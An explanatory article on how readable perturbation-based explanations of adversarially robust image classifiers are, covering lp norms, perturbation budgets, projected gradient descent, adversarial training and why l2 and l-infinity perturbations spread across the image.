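# How readable to humans are perturbation-based explanations of robust image classifiers?

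## What is a perturbation-based explanation, and why does it need a robust classifier?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list, such as "cougar", "cheetah" or "mosque". Most are neural networks, which do many steps of simple arithmetic using adjustable numbers, called weights, that they learn from labelled pictures. Nobody writes down rules for how such a network distinguishes cougars from cheetahs, so researchers have built methods for explaining its answers afterwards. In one approach, a computer searches for the change to a picture that most raises the classifier's confidence in some class, within a limit on the size of the change. If adding dark spots to a cougar's coat makes the classifier label it "cheetah", the classifier probably responds to spots.

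The alteration is called a *perturbation*, and one found by this kind of search can serve as a *perturbation-based explanation*. The same label often refers to a different family of methods, which hide parts of an image and measure how the output changes. That family appears in *Generating visual explanations from deep networks using implicit neural representations* (2025) and, under the heading of removal, in *Explaining by Removing* (2020). In the methods discussed here, an optimiser chooses the changes and may alter every pixel.

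On a classifier with ordinary training, the search succeeds almost immediately, and the changed picture looks the same as the original or slightly noisy. Changes that mean something to a person appear mainly on *robust* classifiers, which are trained to keep the same output under small changes designed to cause errors.

### Pictures, probabilities and gradients

A classifier receives a colour picture as a list of numbers, $x$. A common input size is 224 by 224 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers between 0 (dark) and 1 (full brightness). A perturbation $\delta$ is a second list of the same length, and the changed picture is $x+\delta$. A *difference map* shows $\delta$ alone, usually magnified, because the raw values are too small to see.

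The network computes one score $z_c$ for each class $c$, and a function known as softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_c \exp(z_c)}$$

The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability. A *loss* measures how badly the probabilities fit a chosen label. The usual loss, cross-entropy, equals $-\log p_k$, where $p_k$ is the probability the classifier gives to label $k$. It is zero when the classifier is certain of $k$, about 0.7 when $p_k$ is 0.5, and about 4.6 when $p_k$ is 0.01. The *input gradient* of the loss lists how fast the loss changes as each of the 150,528 input values changes. One backward pass through the network computes the whole list, so the search takes little compute.

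### Norms, budgets and the search

A limit on the size of $\delta$ requires a way to measure size. The $l_p$ norms are the standard family:

$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

With $p=1$ this adds up the absolute changes. With $p=2$ it is ordinary straight-line distance. As $p$ goes to infinity only the largest single change counts, and the result is the l-infinity norm. A picture of just four values is enough to show the difference:

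| Perturbation | l1 | l1.5 | l2 | l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0, 0, 0) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Both perturbations make the same total change, so their l1 norms are equal. The other norms are smaller for the evenly spread perturbation, increasingly so as $p$ grows.

A *budget*, written $\varepsilon$, is the largest size a perturbation may have, as measured by a given norm. *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) used budgets of 400 in l1, 50 in l1.5 and 12 in l2 for the same task. An l2 budget of 12 spread evenly over an image's 150,528 values changes each by about 0.03, or eight of the 256 brightness levels of an ordinary image file. The same budget could instead turn 48 pixels from black to white and leave the rest unchanged.

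The explanation is then the solution of an optimisation problem:

$$\max_{\delta}\; p_k(x+\delta) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon \;\text{ and every value of } x+\delta \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

*Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (Augustin, Meinke and Hein, 2020) defines visual counterfactuals this way, using the l2 norm. The new image is a *visual counterfactual* if the classifier's prediction changes from another class to $k$. The definition also lets $k$ be the class already predicted, in which case the search is for changes that would increase the classifier's confidence in that class.

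An older formulation has no budget. It minimises the loss plus $\lambda$ times the distance from the original picture, where $\lambda$ sets how much the distance counts relative to the loss. Boreiko and colleagues prefer a budget because $\lambda$ has no direct interpretation. A search with a budget continues after the classifier's answer flips and returns the change within the budget that lowers the loss most. This change may be much larger than the smallest one that flips the answer. No single budget suits all pictures, and Boreiko and colleagues recommend letting the viewer vary it and watch the change grow.

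The standard way to solve the problem approximately is *projected gradient descent*:

1. Start from the original picture, with $\delta = 0$ or a small random perturbation.
2. Compute the input gradient of the loss for the target class $k$ at $x+\delta$.
3. Move $\delta$ a short step in the direction that lowers this loss. With an l-infinity budget the step commonly uses only the sign of each gradient value, so every pixel value moves by the same amount.
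4. If $\delta$ has outgrown the budget, replace it with the nearest perturbation that fits. For l2 this means shrinking everything by one factor: a perturbation of size 15 under a budget of 12 shrinks to 0.8 of itself. For l-infinity it means cutting off each value at $\pm\varepsilon$. Then trim any brightness that has left the range from 0 to 1.
5. Repeat from step 2, typically a few dozen times.

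This search is not guaranteed to find the best perturbation. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested this on small images by restarting a search for high loss from up to 100,000 random points around the same picture. The runs ended at very similar losses, so one run is about as good as another, but their end points were far apart, in directions nearly at right angles to each other. This hardly matters to an attacker, but it is a reason for some caution when a perturbation is used as an explanation, because the perturbation shown may be one of many that work equally well.

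### Two questions about a mistake

Roberts and Tsiligkaridis (2021) pointed out in *Controllably Sparse Perturbations of Robust Classifiers for Explaining Predictions* that when a classifier gets a picture wrong, the choice of target class determines what the perturbation explains. Pushing the picture further towards the wrong prediction addresses "Why did the model make this mistake?", because the search exaggerates the features that already supported that class. Pushing it towards the true label addresses "What could have corrected this mistake?"

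They tried both on a robust classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs commonly used with 1,000 classes, using 30 steps and an l2 budget of 12. The classifier had labelled one photograph of a sidewinder, a desert rattlesnake, as a horned viper. The push towards "horned viper" made the spikes over the snake's eyes more pronounced, while the push towards "sidewinder" strengthened the blotches on its skin. Roberts and Tsiligkaridis infer that the classifier had learned horns as a mark of horned vipers and that the sidewinder's pointed brows caused the error. In a photograph of a mosque that the classifier had mislabelled, the push towards "mosque" added a minaret rising from the dome, and they suspect that most mosques in the training pictures have minarets.

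These readings are plausible and show what the method is for. But the people who made the pictures interpreted only a few examples, and did no follow-up test such as erasing the minarets from other photographs and checking whether the classifier's confidence falls. Roberts and Tsiligkaridis also took the diffuse perturbation towards "sidewinder" as a hint that the classifier has difficulty distinguishing the two snakes. This inference looks weak because, as they note, l2 perturbations are generally diffuse, so the spread may be due more to the norm than to any difficulty with the snakes.

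### The same search produces adversarial examples

The optimisation problem is older than its use for explanation. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reported that deep networks misclassify some altered images, called *adversarial examples*, that people cannot distinguish from the originals. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) showed that a single step is often enough to create one. They computed the input gradient of the loss, kept only the signs, and moved every pixel value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. They changed an ImageNet classifier's answer with an $\varepsilon$ of 0.007, which matches the smallest brightness step an 8-bit image can record.

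Their explanation starts with a score that is a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values, with weights of average magnitude $m$. If each value moves by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the score rises by $\varepsilon m n$. With $n = 150{,}528$ and $\varepsilon = 0.007$, the score rises by more than $1{,}000m$, even though each value changes by only 0.007. Random noise of the same size changes the score far less, because its contributions mostly cancel. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, note that random noise must be very strong to fool most networks, while a tiny worst-case perturbation that fools them exists for virtually any picture.

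When counterfactual explanations entered machine learning, *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) described an adversarial perturbation as "a counterfactual by a different name". It added that the usual attacks make small changes to many variables, whereas a person would want a few readable changes. In *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, Freiesleben (2020) distinguishes the two partly by how strictly the new input must be close to the old one, and partly by the true label. An adversarial example must be misclassified, but a counterfactual can be classified correctly. If the changed picture really does show a cheetah, "cheetah" is the right answer and the explanation is still valid. The mathematics of the search has no term for the true label of the changed picture, so whether the result is an explanation or an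 attack depends on the classifier.

On a standard classifier, the perturbation is nearly always an adversarial attack. Augustin and colleagues ran the search on one and immediately got very high confidence in each target class, with only high-frequency noise in the picture. Boreiko and colleagues saw the same with a standard ImageNet network.

A classifier can respond to patterns that nobody can see because they help it predict the correct class. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a toy problem that has two classes, $+1$ and $-1$. One feature agrees with the class 95% of the time. Another 10,000 features (the number is for illustration) are almost pure noise, each with a random spread of 1 and an average of only 0.03 in the direction of the correct class. Each is nearly useless on its own, but their average is right more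 than 99% of the time, so a classifier trained only for accuracy will rely on it. Shifting each weak feature by 0.06 towards the wrong class is a tiny change compared with the spread of 1, but it reverses the sign of the average. This classifier's accuracy then falls below 1%, while one that uses only the strong feature stays at 95%.

Real photographs appear to contain such faint signals. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues perturbed each training picture slightly until a standard classifier assigned it to another class, then relabelled it with that class. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled, with pictures of dogs labelled "cat", for example. A new classifier trained on this set still did well on ordinary, correctly labelled test pictures, so the invisible perturbations carried information that predicts the class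 of ordinary pictures. Ilyas and colleagues call such patterns *non-robust features*.

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) tested whether a perturbation made for one network also affects four others that differ only in their random starting weights. At small perturbation budgets, a sizable share did not. They call these adversarial bugs, meaning weaknesses specific to one set of weights, and found that at larger budgets a larger share of perturbations used non-robust features instead. A perturbation of a standard classifier may therefore reflect either a real regularity that people cannot see or a quirk of one training run. A viewer cannot tell which it is, and neither is readable to a person.

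### Adversarial training

The remedy is to change the classifier. *Adversarial training* replaces the ordinary goal, low loss on the training pictures, with low loss on the worst versions of those pictures within a budget. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the weights, $y$ the correct label, $L$ the loss, and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over pictures. The inner maximisation is the attack, in which projected gradient descent searches for the perturbation that increases the loss most on each picture. The outer minimisation is the training, which adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on those attacked pictures. The two alternate, with new attacks computed against the current weights at every step. Patterns that a perturbation within the budget can reverse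 don't help in this training, so the classifier must rely on patterns that are harder to reverse.

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on unmodified images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, Augustin and colleagues measured 96.2% accuracy for a standard classifier and 90.8% for an adversarially trained one. Under attacks with an l2 norm of up to 0.5, accuracy fell to 0.0% for the standard classifier and 70.4% for the robust one. The robust classifier has also learned different features, so a readable perturbation generated with it explains that classifier, but is at best indirect evidence about the standard network that someone may actually be using.

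### What robust classifiers turned out to show

Researchers developed adversarial training for security, and its effect on pictures was a by-product. In 2018 Tsipras and colleagues found that the input gradients of standard classifiers looked like noise, while those of robust classifiers followed edges and other features that people also see. They then ran the attack with budgets far larger than those used in training. On ImageNet photographs grouped into a few broad animal classes, they trained with an l2 budget of 1 and attacked with a budget of 40. The attacked pictures for standard classifiers still looked like noisy versions of the original. Those for robust classifiers took on features of another class, and a person could often mistake them for members of that class. Tsipras and colleagues called the gradient experiments exploratory. They suggested that this happens because training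 against changes that people ignore leaves the classifier with features that people notice. Later researchers have offered more specific explanations.

A year later, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues applied this observation in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019). Using one robust classifier and projected gradient descent towards a chosen class, they generated images from blurry random starting points, filled in missing regions and turned hand-drawn sketches into photograph-like images. The ImageNet classifier they used for generation was only 45% accurate. More recently, *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) uses a robust classifier's gradients to steer an image generator. It also cites Srinivas and Fleuret (2021), who showed that one can alter a standard classifier's gradients arbitrarily without affecting its accuracy, which explains the preference for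 a robust one.

Santurkar and colleagues described the effect as unique to robust classifiers, a claim that now needs qualifying. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (Fort and Whitaker, 2025) used CLIP, a network that matches pictures to captions and has had no adversarial training. Optimising the pixels directly gave the usual noise. But the method produced recognisable volcanoes and winter streets when it built the picture as a sum of layers at many resolutions, from 1 × 1 to 224 × 224, and optimised all the layers together under random shifts and added noise. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) explains standard classifiers by using an image generator to supply the pictures and a separate robust network to measure how far apart they are.

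A perturbation-based explanation needs a robust classifier when the search works directly on pixels and is limited only by a norm. Other methods use outside help to make the images readable, which makes it hard to tell how much of the picture comes from the classifier and how much from the help. Ilyas and colleagues warned in 2019 that forcing explanations of a standard classifier to look natural hides features that the classifier really uses. Similarly, Boreiko and colleagues work directly on pixels with a robust classifier because they want to show its behaviour without the influence of a second model.

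### Clear, recognisable, informative

"Readable" can mean several things, and the research does not always distinguish them. One meaning is that a picture looks sharp, realistic and free of artefacts. Even this is hard to measure, because two automatic scores can rank the same pictures differently. On the Inception Score, the ImageNet pictures of Santurkar and colleagues scored 259, against 233 for BigGAN, a leading image generator of the time. On the Fréchet Inception Distance, where lower is better, they scored 36.0 against BigGAN's 7.4. The Inception Score is higher for pictures that a second classifier labels with confidence, and Santurkar and colleagues suspect that this raised their score because their pictures are, in a sense, adversarial examples.

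A separate question is whether a person who sees the changed picture, or only the difference map, can recognize what has appeared in it. A blurred minaret may be easier to name than a crisp texture. Experimenters can test recognition by asking people who do not know the target class what they see.

Understanding the classifier takes more than seeing a change clearly or naming it. Someone may see a sharp minaret on the mosque, name it correctly, and still not know whether the classifier depends on minarets in general, whether it would fail to recognize a mosque without one, or whether other changes would have worked equally well. Researchers can test this understanding by checking whether the pictures help people predict the classifier's answers on new images or find a fault in what it has learned.

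## Why do l2 and l-infinity perturbations spread over the whole image?

Turning a cougar into a cheetah should only require changes to the coat. But when Boreiko and colleagues used a robust ImageNet classifier to make this change with an l2 budget, the difference map showed changes all over the photograph, including the background. Much of this spread follows from how the norm measures size, which we can again show with an image of four values.

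### The best single step

Let $g$ be the input gradient of $\log p_k$, the logarithm of the classifier's confidence in the target class. For a small perturbation,

$$\log p_k(x+\delta) \approx \log p_k(x) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

The best single step makes this sum as large as possible while keeping $\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon$. Each $\delta_i$ should clearly have the same sign as $g_i$. Its size depends on a comparison of gain and cost. Increasing $|\delta_i|$ slightly adds $|g_i|$ per unit of change to the sum, and it uses up the budget at a rate of $p|\delta_i|^{p-1}$. At the best perturbation the ratio of gain to cost is the same for every value, because otherwise shifting some change from a value with a low ratio to one with a high ratio would be an improvement. So $|\delta_i|^{p-1}$ must be proportional to $|g_i|$. Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization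 Family for Adversarial Examples*, give the full solution for $p$ between 1 and infinity:

$$\delta_i = \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(g_i)\left(\frac{|g_i|}{\|g\|_q}\right)^{\frac{1}{p-1}}, \qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1$$

The step raises $\log p_k$ by about $\varepsilon\|g\|_q$, where $\|\cdot\|_q$ is the *dual norm*. Adversarial training in effect penalises this quantity.

For l2 the exponent is 1, so the change is proportional to the gradient. For l1.5 it is 2, so a value with twice the gradient changes four times as much. As $p$ goes to infinity the exponent goes to 0, and every value changes by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its gradient's sign. As $p$ approaches 1 the exponent grows without limit, and the whole change goes to the value with the largest gradient. If several values tie for the largest, the change can be divided among them in any way and work equally well, as *Adversarial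 Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) points out.

With gradient $g = (8, 4, 2, 1)$, the total absolute change divides as follows:

| Norm | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 | Value 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| l2 | 53% | 27% | 13% | 7% |
| l1.5 | 75% | 19% | 5% | 1% |
| l1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When $p$ is above 1, the first small change to a value barely increases the norm. Under l2, for example, a change of 0.001 adds only 0.000001 to the sum of squares. It is therefore worth changing every value whose gradient is not exactly zero, even if the benefit is small. In the l2 row, the two weakest values receive 20% of the change but provide only 6% of the gain in $\log p_k$. So the amount of change a viewer sees at a pixel in such an explanation is a poor guide to how much that pixel contributed.

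The effect is stronger in a real picture because values with small gradients far outnumber those with large ones. Suppose that 1% of the values, all on the animal, have gradients ten times as large as the rest. That 1% receives 1% of the total change under l-infinity, 9% under l2 and about half under l1.5. Under l2, the other 91% of the change is spread thinly over the remaining values.

The formula leaves out the limit on brightness, but Boreiko and colleagues worked out the best step with that limit included. Each value follows the same power rule until it reaches black or white, and any budget it can no longer use goes to the other values. The limit matters most for l1. No value can change by more than 1, so using up an l1 budget of 400 requires changing at least 400 values.

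A search also takes many steps, with a new gradient each time. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts (2020), in *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training*, analysed the Frank-Wolfe method, which moves part of the way towards the best single step at every iteration. They proved that the final perturbation is a weighted average of those single steps, so if a value's gradient changes sign along the way, its upward and downward steps partly cancel. They then measured perturbations for three network designs on small CIFAR-10 pictures, using an l-infinity budget of 8/255 and 20 steps. On adversarially trained networks, the perturbations came close to the largest l2 size that the budget allows, which is possible only if nearly every value ends up near $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$. On standard networks, they were well below that size. The single-step formula therefore describes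 l-infinity perturbations well on robust classifiers. These classifiers, whose perturbations people can read, are also the ones on which the search fills the l-infinity budget most completely.

### Jagged and smooth

Roberts and Tsiligkaridis describe l-infinity perturbations as dense and jagged, and l2 perturbations as smoother but still dense. L-infinity perturbations are jagged because each step uses only the sign of the gradient. If two neighbouring values have gradients of +0.001 and −0.001, the step moves one up by $\varepsilon$ and the other down by $\varepsilon$, so a negligible difference in gradient produces the largest difference the budget allows. In a colour picture, the red, green and blue values of a pixel each go up or down by the same amount, which leaves only eight possible colour changes. A plain background can therefore appear as coloured speckle on a magnified difference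 map.

An l2 step is a scaled copy of the gradient, so it is exactly as smooth. Rozsa, Rudd and Boult (2016), in *Adversarial Diversity and Hard Positive Generation*, used a handwritten digit and a photograph of a goldfish to compare the raw gradient with the sign step, which is used for l-infinity. The sign step changed almost the entire image, including the background, while the raw gradient gave more focused changes. These were standard networks, but the arithmetic is the same for robust ones. According to *Rethinking PGD Attack* (2023), attackers still prefer the sign step when the budget is in l-infinity, even though it discards the gradient's magnitudes.

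Adversarial training also makes perturbations somewhat smoother. Low spatial frequencies in an image are broad gradations of light, and high ones are differences from one pixel to the next. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) reports that a standard classifier's perturbations were evenly distributed over the frequencies, and that adversarial training shifted them towards the low ones. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) found the same shift in perturbations of 2,000 test images. But a smooth perturbation can still be dense, as when a faint tint changes every pixel of a sky.

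### From a budget to a change per value

A perturbation that changes all $d$ values of an image by the same amount $a$ has an l2 size of $a\sqrt{d}$, an l1.5 size of $a\,d^{2/3}$ and an l1 size of $a\,d$. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) used this conversion to give l1, l2 and l-infinity attacks comparable budgets. For an image with 150,528 values, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 388, so the l2 budget of 12 allows a change of about 0.03 per value when spread evenly. This is the largest possible average change, because any uneven spread gives a smaller total change for the same l2 size.

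The next table applies the conversion to the three budgets of Boreiko and colleagues and to the l-infinity budget of 3/255 from *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025). The last column shows the opposite extreme, in which the whole budget goes into turning a few values from black to white.

| Budget | Change per value if spread evenly | Values it could turn from black to white |
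|---|---|---|
| l1, 400 | 0.003 | 400 |
| l1.5, 50 | 0.018 | 353 |
| l2, 12 | 0.031 | 144 |
| l-infinity, 3/255 | 0.012 | none |

Spreading the l1 budget evenly would change each value by less than one brightness step of an ordinary image file, so this budget is only useful for concentrated changes. The l-infinity budget makes such changes impossible.

Matching budgets by this conversion allows more concentrated change under l1 than under l2. When Roberts and Tsiligkaridis had a classifier draw objects on random noise, they used an l2 budget of 35 and multiplied it by 388 to get the budget for their sparse method, about 13,600 in l1. The two budgets allow the same change if it is spread evenly over the image, but the l2 budget lets only about 400 pixels change from black to white, while the l1 budget lets about 4,500. Some of the difference between the resulting pictures may therefore come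 from the sparse method's larger budget for concentrated changes.

### Norm, gradient and budget

The norm is only one reason these perturbations are dense. The gradient may itself be dense, and the budget may be larger than needed to change the class.

Boreiko and colleagues compared norms using the same classifier and the same photograph of a Samoyed, a large white dog, with "Pomeranian" as the target class. They measured the average distance of the changes from the dog's outline, weighting each pixel by how much it changed. The distance was 77.8 pixels with the l2 budget of 12 and 2.9 pixels with the l1.5 budget of 50. Both searches began with the same gradient, so the gradient alone cannot explain the gap. This example is extreme, but they also measured the overlap between the object and the pixels that carry 95% of the change over 2,048 photographs. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match,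 the scores were close, at 0.38 for l1.5 and 0.35 for l2. The score falls both when an l2 perturbation spills over the outline and when an l1.5 perturbation leaves parts of the object unchanged, so quite different pictures can get similar scores.

In *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) show how the norm affects the least important parts of an image. They studied universal perturbations, each of which pushes many different photographs towards one class, and tested random patches of them separately. The most effective patches looked most like the target class. Under l2, patches that were ineffective on their own were also faint, as one would expect when the norm limits the total change across the image. Under l-infinity, they were about as strong as the effective ones, because the norm limits the change to each pixel separately. The ineffective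 patches still contributed to the whole, since the perturbation worked less well when they were blanked out or replaced with copies of the best patch. The classifiers had standard training, so this effect may differ in size on robust ones.

How widely a perturbation spreads also depends on what the norm measures. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) applied an l-infinity limit to the spatial frequencies of a perturbation instead of its pixel values. On CIFAR-10 pictures, the changes were more concentrated on the object. A perturbation can contain all frequencies and still occupy a small part of the picture, as a single bright dot does, with every frequency present in equal amounts.

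The gradient matters most for l2, where the first step copies it. If only 1% of the values had a non-zero gradient, the first l2 step would change only those values. In practice, gradients look scattered and grainy. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) trace part of the graininess to the ReLU, a standard component of image classifiers. The ReLU returns its input when positive and zero otherwise, so it has a sharp corner at zero. They trained otherwise identical networks with this corner rounded to different degrees. On three sets of pictures, one of them at two resolutions, more rounding gave gradients with less fine detail. This shows that some of what looks like noise in an explanation comes from the network's design and would be there whatever norm the search used. The experiment is about fine detail, though,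 and a smoother gradient can still cover the whole picture.

In the linear approximation, doubling the budget $\varepsilon$ doubles every change, so each pixel's share of the total change stays the same. The picture can still look denser, because an ordinary image file rounds away changes below about 0.002, and a larger budget lifts more of the faint ones above that level. In a full search, the formula also divides by the size of the gradient, so the steps stay just as long when the classifier is already nearly certain and the gradient has almost vanished. The search then uses the rest of the budget for small gains in confidence. For the Samoyed, the l1.5 perturbation reached a confidence of 0.94 in "Pomeranian" and the l2 perturbation 0.99, so the changes far from the dog accompanied a gain of only five percentage points. To check for the budget's effect, one can lower it until the classifier's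 answer only just flips. Any density that remains comes from the norm or the gradient.

### Does a diffuse perturbation mean a hard distinction?

Roberts and Tsiligkaridis could still be right that their diffuse "sidewinder" perturbation reflects a hard distinction between two snakes. The gradient of $\log p_k$ is a weighted mixture of class differences:

$$g = \sum_c p_c\,(\nabla z_k - \nabla z_c)$$

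If the classifier has learned a clear mark that separates the two snakes, $\nabla z_k - \nabla z_c$ should be large at that mark and small elsewhere. If it has learned no such mark, the values are small everywhere, and the search scales up this weak pattern until it reaches the perturbation budget, which would produce a diffuse perturbation.

$g$ also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the rival classes. When one rival has nearly all of it, $g$ contains only what separates that class from the target, but when many rivals share it, $g$ averages many patterns and may blur. Lyu and colleagues interpreted their results on handwritten digits this way. The digits that a small network confused with one other digit changed most legibly, with a 3 closing up into an 8 and part of a 6 disappearing to leave a 5. Fuzzy results generally went with low confidence. If this holds for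 photographs, a diffuse perturbation suggests doubt among many classes, and a hard choice between two snakes could produce a clear one. Their evidence is a single row of ten digits, which they interpreted after seeing the results.

One picture is not enough to tell whether a perturbation is spread out because of the norm or because the classifier finds the two classes hard to distinguish. A study could test this on many pictures by fixing the norm and the budget, measuring what share of each perturbation falls on the 1% of values that change most, and comparing that share with how often the classifier confuses the two classes. Since the norm would be fixed, it could not explain differences between pictures. The study would also need to account for the area a feature covers. A sidewinder's blotches run the length of its body, so a perturbation that strengthens them will be spread out even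 if the classifier finds the distinction easy. Without such a study, the norm and the blotches remain simpler explanations for the spread than the difficulty of the distinction.

### Magnification, scaling and colour

Roberts and Tsiligkaridis magnified their difference maps five times and Rozsa and colleagues ten times, with grey for no change. Greater magnification makes a perturbation look more evenly spread, because a screen cannot show values beyond black and white. For example, on a scale from 0 to 1 with mid-grey for no change, a change of 0.3 is ten times as large as a change of 0.03. After fivefold magnification, the larger change is cut off at 0.5 and the smaller one shows as 0.15, a ratio of about 3. At tenfold, the ratio is below 2.

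Dividing by the largest value has the opposite effect. A few extreme values then set the scale, and everything else looks blank. *SmoothGrad* (2017) caps values in gradient maps at the 99th percentile because the maps could otherwise turn out almost entirely black. Park and colleagues cut their perturbations off at three standard deviations and stretched the rest to fill the range from black to white. This stretching hides the size of the budget, since an l-infinity perturbation with every value at $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ comes out as pure black and white in each colour channel, whether $\varepsilon$ is 1/255 or 50/255.

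Colour involves similar choices. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) shows the same maps as absolute values and with separate colours for positive and negative values. Absolute values hide whether the search brightened or darkened a spot. Boreiko and colleagues added them up over the colour channels for their distance measurement. This also counts a pixel that became slightly redder and slightly less green as two changes, although its brightness may hardly have changed.

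Some maps are easier to read when added to the image. Lyu and colleagues found that their perturbations, at ten times their strength, made little sense alone but visibly changed the shapes of the digits when added to them.

Such choices affect how people judge saliency maps, which mark the regions important to a classifier. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, asked people whether a saliency map matched an object in a photograph. The answers depended on whether the map appeared as a solid mask, contour lines or a heatmap. People also more readily accepted maps that covered too much of the picture than maps that covered too little. The maps were coarse blobs from a method called Grad-CAM, so the results may not carry over to the fine texture of a perturbation.

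Even a numerical measure of density depends on the scale used for the values. *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods* (2022) defines sparsity as the largest value divided by the mean, and notes that two maps can rank the pixels identically and still look very differently focused. For the gradient (8, 4, 2, 1), the sparsity is 1 for the l-infinity step, 2.1 for l2, 3.0 for l1.5 and 4 for l1. The l2 and l1.5 steps have the same ranking, and the l1.5 changes are proportional to the squares of the l2 changes. Squaring the values of a single l2 step before scaling them for display would therefore make its difference map look exactly like that of a single l1.5 step, although the two altered photographs would still differ.

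## Why can a robust classifier have sparse gradients and still give dense perturbations?

Several research groups have found that training with an l-infinity budget makes a classifier's input gradients sparser, with large values at some pixels and tiny ones at most others. Yet an l-infinity perturbation computed for the same classifier changes nearly every pixel value by the full budget. Both can be true because training responds to the sizes of the gradient values and shrinks most of them towards zero, but not exactly to zero. The l-infinity search uses only their signs, so a gradient of 0.001 moves its pixel value as far as a gradient of 1.

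### A penalty on the gradient

Let $g$ now be the input gradient of the loss for the correct label. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, apply the dual-norm rule for the best single step to this loss:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta)\;\approx\; L(x)+\varepsilon\,\|g\|_q, \qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1$$

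Adversarial training minimises the left-hand side, so to a first approximation it is ordinary training plus a penalty on the dual norm of the gradient. This is the l1 norm for an l-infinity budget and the l2 norm for an l2 budget. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues analysed a version that trains on original and attacked pictures in equal parts, which halves the penalty. The approximation held well in their experiments.

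A linear example shows why the choice of norm matters. Suppose that a score is a weighted sum of four pixel values, and that two classes differ by 1 in the first value and by 0.5 in each of the others. The weights (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0.57, 0.29, 0.29, 0.29) both separate the classes by a score of about 1. An attack with a budget of 0.4 can lower the score by these amounts:

| Weights | l-infinity attack | l2 attack |
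|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| (0.57, 0.29, 0.29, 0.29) | 0.57 | 0.30 |

Training against the l-infinity attack favours the concentrated weights, while training against the l2 attack favours the spread-out ones. A linear model's weights are the input gradient of its score, so l-infinity training gives the sparser gradient here.

Now suppose that training leaves the other three weights small but not zero, so that the weights are (1, 0.001, −0.001, 0.001). An l2 step is proportional to the weights, so it changes almost only the first pixel. The l-infinity step is $(\varepsilon, \varepsilon, -\varepsilon, \varepsilon)$. Three quarters of the change goes to pixels that together provide 0.3% of the rise in the score. If their weights were exactly zero, the l-infinity step would not change those pixels, but trained networks rarely produce exact zeros.

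### Early evidence for sparser explanations

Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, studied how l-infinity training treats weak features in one-layer models, where each input has a single weight. They defined a feature's strength $a$ as the average, over the data, of its value times the class label, $+1$ or $-1$. For a feature that is independent of the others within each class, and whose weight has the correct sign, they proved that a training step changes the size of the weight, on average, by at most a positive factor times $a-\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget, so the weight shrinks on average if $a$ is less than $\varepsilon$.

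In the toy problem of Tsipras and colleagues, the weak features have a strength of 0.03 and the strong one has a strength of 0.9 and agrees with the class 95% of the time. With a budget of 0.06, the weights of the weak features must shrink on average, while the weight of the strong feature can still grow. The proof covers one idealised training step and doesn't identify the weights at the end of training.

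To test the idea on deeper networks, Chalasani and colleagues used *integrated gradients*, which averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline image to the input image, then multiplies the average by the difference between the two images. They measured sparsity with the Gini index, which is 0 when all values are equal and approaches 1 when all but one are zero. For comparison, they trained other models normally but with an l1 penalty on the weights. The table shows how much each training method raised the Gini index compared with ordinary training.

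| Data | l-infinity training | l1 penalty on weights |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.06 | 0.004 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.06 | 0.008 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.081 | 0.022 |
| Mushroom (tabular) | 0.06 | 0.06 |
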